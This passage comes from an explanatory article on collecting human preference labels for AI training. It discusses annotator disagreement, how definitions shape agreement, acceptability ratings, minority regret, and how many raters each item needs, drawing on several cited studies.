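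On a large collection of real conversations, two models disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 when given the full one, a 57-fold reduction. The experiment doesn't show that long definitions help people agree, because the human annotators never worked from a short one.

Some of that reduction may come from a narrower definition. The full version excludes fiction without a real target and hostility toward the AI, among other things, which leaves fewer cases to disagree about. In the extreme case, a rule that classified every conversation as harmless would produce perfect agreement.

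#### Does agreement settle the dispute?

Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that their definitions are prescriptive. Their sources conflicted over whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so they debated the question and wrote a ruling. Annotators who follow the ruling will agree on the label, but some may still think it is wrong.

Suppose a developer defines a helpful medical answer as one that refers the person to their prescriber before discussing anything else. Ruth and Sam would then both label the cautious answer as more helpful, even though Ruth would still rather receive the direct one.

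To find out what a definition has changed, a developer could ask annotators which response in each pair fits the definition better and which they prefer. If a clearer definition leads Ruth and Sam to agree on both questions, they had probably misunderstood each other. If it leads them to agree only on the first, the definition has imposed one side's preference on the label.

A definition can also shift a dispute to the question of which rule applies, instead of ending it. The strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the real conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different rules from the same document, and a person could choose between those rules only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

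### When several answers are acceptable

A pairwise comparison requires annotators to pick a winner even if they would accept either answer. *Hidden Consensus* removed this requirement by asking participants to mark each response as acceptable or not. The study had 20 participants in Malaysia and used 107 prompts about local life, with three responses per prompt. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt.

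On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical workplace advice, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the second one.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating were an independent random event with that probability, at least two responses would win a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows only that participants found most responses acceptable. The participants' written reasons suggest that some responses did appeal to different cultural perspectives, but the 79% isn't evidence of this.

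A reward model also keeps a score for every response, so the runner-up disappears only if the developer then optimizes hard against those scores.

Asking people whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which they prefer, shows how serious a disagreement is. Suppose Ruth prefers a direct answer and Sam prefers the alternative. If both answers are acceptable to both of them, the developer can choose either without failing anyone badly. If Sam finds the direct answer unacceptable while Ruth would accept either, the developer may have a reason to favor Sam's choice. A simple comparison would record the same labels in both cases.

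### Should developers preserve disagreement?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu et al., 2025) argues that researchers should preserve variation in human labels because it reflects the diversity of human values, whether or not it improves a model's performance. Researchers first treated this variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve performance. Selbstzweck is German for an end in itself. The argument doesn't cover variation caused by errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button.

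They recommend choosing annotators as carefully as a survey chooses respondents, publishing each annotator's labels, and collecting ratings and written judgments as well as comparisons. They acknowledge that this costs more and that in practice it is hard to tell an error from a real difference.

The claim about intrinsic value is open to question. Labels presumably deserve respect because they express a person's view, and some don't, as shown by the participant who gave three identical greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. A developer may also have good reasons to reject a view that someone does hold. A simpler argument for keeping individual labels is that a developer can still pool them later, but can't recover them if only the pooled result was saved.

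#### The case for a single target

Developers who keep the labels separate still have to decide how the model should behave, because it has to send some reply. They need a default for new users they know nothing about.

Some labels are also errors, and combining labels from several people reduces the effect of those errors. A stricter approach is to keep only unanimous labels. *RLBFF* (2025) does this to build a benchmark for reward models, and *BenchPreS* (2026) does it to avoid borderline cases, such as a formatting style that some annotators find readable and others find out of place in formal writing.

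Removing items on which annotators disagree is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but it discards sincere disagreements along with errors. It also leaves some contested items in the dataset, where they look uncontroversial, because three randomly chosen annotators will agree a quarter of the time even if the population is evenly divided on a question.

Another argument for a single target is that a developer can choose it openly and write it down, so people can criticize it and ask for changes. Pooled training also produces a policy, but an unwritten one that depends on who the annotators were and which responses they compared. People can only criticize the target if the developer publishes it, though, and Berlin and Swanda have withheld their definitions because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior.

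Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise modeled on courts. A court must issue one ruling, but it also records dissenting opinions. A developer could similarly train a model's default behavior on a stated rule and keep the individual labels to check which people that default serves badly.

One measure they propose for this is minority regret, which is how much a group loses compared with a model built for that group. In the earlier example, Ruth gave the direct answer 3 points and the cautious one 1, and Sam did the reverse. If the default is direct, Sam's regret is 2 and Ruth's is 0. An equally clear answer halfway between the two would get 2 points from each, so both would have a regret of 1. The labels can show this trade-off but not which default is fairer.

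Training can also treat different kinds of disagreement differently. When the preference depends on context, the developer can include that context in the reward model's input. When people are persistently divided, the developer can train the reward model to predict separate scores or a distribution of scores, as distributional preference learning does. When most annotators have no preference, the best target is a score gap near zero.

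### How many annotators for each pair?

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect one label on each of many items or many labels on each of a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (2025) to find out how many labels it takes to show that one model matches human judgments better than another.

Researchers fitted simulated populations to real datasets. One simulated model's answers came from the same distribution as people's, and the other's were partly random. They then varied the number of labels and raters per item and tested whether the difference between the models was statistically significant.

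The best division depended on the measure. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common answer matches the human majority, while total variation measures how far the model's proportions of answers are from the human proportions. If people split 60/40 on whether a comment is toxic and a model splits 90/10, its accuracy is perfect, but its total variation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, and the number of raters per item that worked best with it.

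| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a general audience, concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

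The larger numbers need some caution, because a benchmark with 500 labels and 80 raters per item would contain only six items, far too few to cover the subjects people ask chatbots about. The best number also depends on the statistical test. With the same budgets, only five to seven raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation. Pandita and colleagues didn't check their recommendations by collecting new data, which they say was beyond their budget.

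The simulation also treated every label as independent, although one strict rater can affect the labels on many items. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real data in which the same people had rated whole batches of comments. When those batches were kept together, comparing accuracy on toxic comments took 2,500 labels instead of 500. This problem could be detected only because the data included a code for each rater.

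### What to record

Finding a contested direction is harder than comparing two models because a researcher has to show that the same people take the same sides across many pairs. This requirement affects what the developer should record.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A lasting code for each annotator | Linking one person's choices across pairs |
| Pairs that many annotators judge | Comparing people on exactly the same material |
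| Some questions asked twice | Separating persistent disagreement from random variation |
| "No preference", and whether each response is acceptable | Separating indifference from division, and mild dislike from rejection |
| The instructions and the user's context | Checking whether people answered the same question |

The first three requirements are the most important for recovering contested directions. Community Alignment meets the first well because its comparisons come from 3,603 people, who made a median of 67 each (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). PRISM also identifies its participants, but they almost never judged the same responses.

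A researcher can fit a direction for each person without shared pairs, meaning pairs of responses that more than one person has judged, by assuming that each person's direction is the same for every kind of prompt. Shared pairs let the researcher check that assumption, which could fail if a person's direction reverses in role-play. When two people choose different responses from the same pair, differences in the texts they read can't explain the disagreement.

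Recording response times may also help, because someone who chooses quickly probably sees a larger difference between the options than someone who hesitates. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model needs more than either/or choices to adapt to unfamiliar preferences from a few examples, and that adding response times helps.

A developer who can afford 24,000 labels might recruit 200 people and ask each for 120. Everyone could judge the same 60 pairs, then judge 20 of those again some weeks later with the responses in the opposite order. Each person's other 40 labels could go to pairs nobody else sees, adding 8,000 pairs to the dataset. Each shared pair would have 200 first answers and about 67 repeated ones. For an evenly split pair with little persistent disagreement, the standard error would be about 0.12, compared with 0.18 when 32 people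 answer twice.

The shared pairs should also vary the features that audits of preference datasets pick out, such as length and format, independently of one another.
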